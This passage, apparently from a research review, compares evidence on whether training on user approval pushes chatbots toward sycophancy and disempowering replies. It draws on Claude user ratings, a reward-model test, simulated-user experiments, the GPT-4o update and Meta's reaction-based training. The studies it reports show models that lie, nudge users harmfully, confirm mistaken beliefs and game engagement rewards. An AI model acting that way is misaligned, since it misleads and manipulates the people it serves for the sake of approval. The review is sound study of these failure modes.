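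Sharma and colleagues studied approval using a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. This pattern held across subjects and supports the worry that users' immediate approval can reward replies that are bad for them.

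An important weakness of the comparison is that it uses different conversations with different users, not two replies to the same person. Someone who comes to Claude for validation may rate it highly whatever it says, and that tendency cancels out when training compares several replies to one prompt. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so applying them to every reply would no longer be one-step training.

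In a second test, which avoids the weakness of the first, the researchers used purpose-written prompts to examine a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes preferred the response with greater disempowerment potential and didn't reliably discourage such responses. This links the problem more closely to one-step training, although it doesn't show that a chatbot trained with the reward model would behave the same way.

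In some conversations, the user's messages showed that harm had probably occurred. Users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude often regretted it immediately and said the words didn't sound like them. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them kept believing them. A rating collected a week later might therefore penalise the ghostwritten message but not the false belief. Final reward has the same weakness in Bob's case. Each pattern comes from about fifty instances summarised by a language model, so they illustrate the two possibilities but don't show how common either is.

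The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to these models, because it was gradual and the people giving feedback may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal troubles. We therefore can't conclude from the trend that newer training makes models more disempowering.

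### The results compared

| Evidence | Who gave the feedback | Did credit pass between turns? | What was measured | Main result | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* | Annotators, for models trained with RLHF | Tests cover single replies | Agreement with users | Models tend to confirm users' beliefs | One reply is enough, though the cause is unclear |
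| Wen and colleagues | Human evaluators | No later turn needed | Whether people accept wrong answers | RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing | One reply is enough |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | Simulated users | No | Harmful encouragement and agreement | Targeting with only 2% gameable users (therapy) | One reply is enough |
| Williams and colleagues, booking and advice | Simulated users | Yes, over two turns | Lies and harmful nudging | Both increased | Longer objectives can reward influence, but one-step causes remain possible |
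| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users, among other signals | None described | User response and, later, observed behavior | Sycophancy; no figures published in the account | One reply is enough, with selection letting the model through |
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Meta AI users and annotators | No | Love reactions and style | Up to 28% more reactions; "bye" in up to 2.8% of replies | One-step reward changes behavior, but myopically |
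| *CharacterFlywheel* | Mainly annotators; users in release tests | Not in reinforcement learning | Engagement over a week | Seven of eight releases improved it | Practice reaches beyond one reply through selection |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users | Not a training experiment | Approval of risky conversations | Thumbs-up rates above average | Users may reward harmful replies |

None of these studies compares one-turn and multi-turn training on real users. The two-turn settings with simulated users come closest to the mechanism at issue in the myopic view, but they don't separate the effect of shared credit from that of a longer conversation. The company results come from real users but mostly measure approval and engagement, which would rise whether a chatbot had become more useful or better at winning people over.

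Meta's test of Love reactions already has much of what the experiment on horizons proposed above needs, because it randomly assigned real users to models that differed only in the weight of one reward. Another model could be trained with each reply given credit for reactions later in the same conversation. If that model stopped saying goodbye, this would show that it had learned to take later turns into account, but only measurements of the users themselves could show how it kept them talking.
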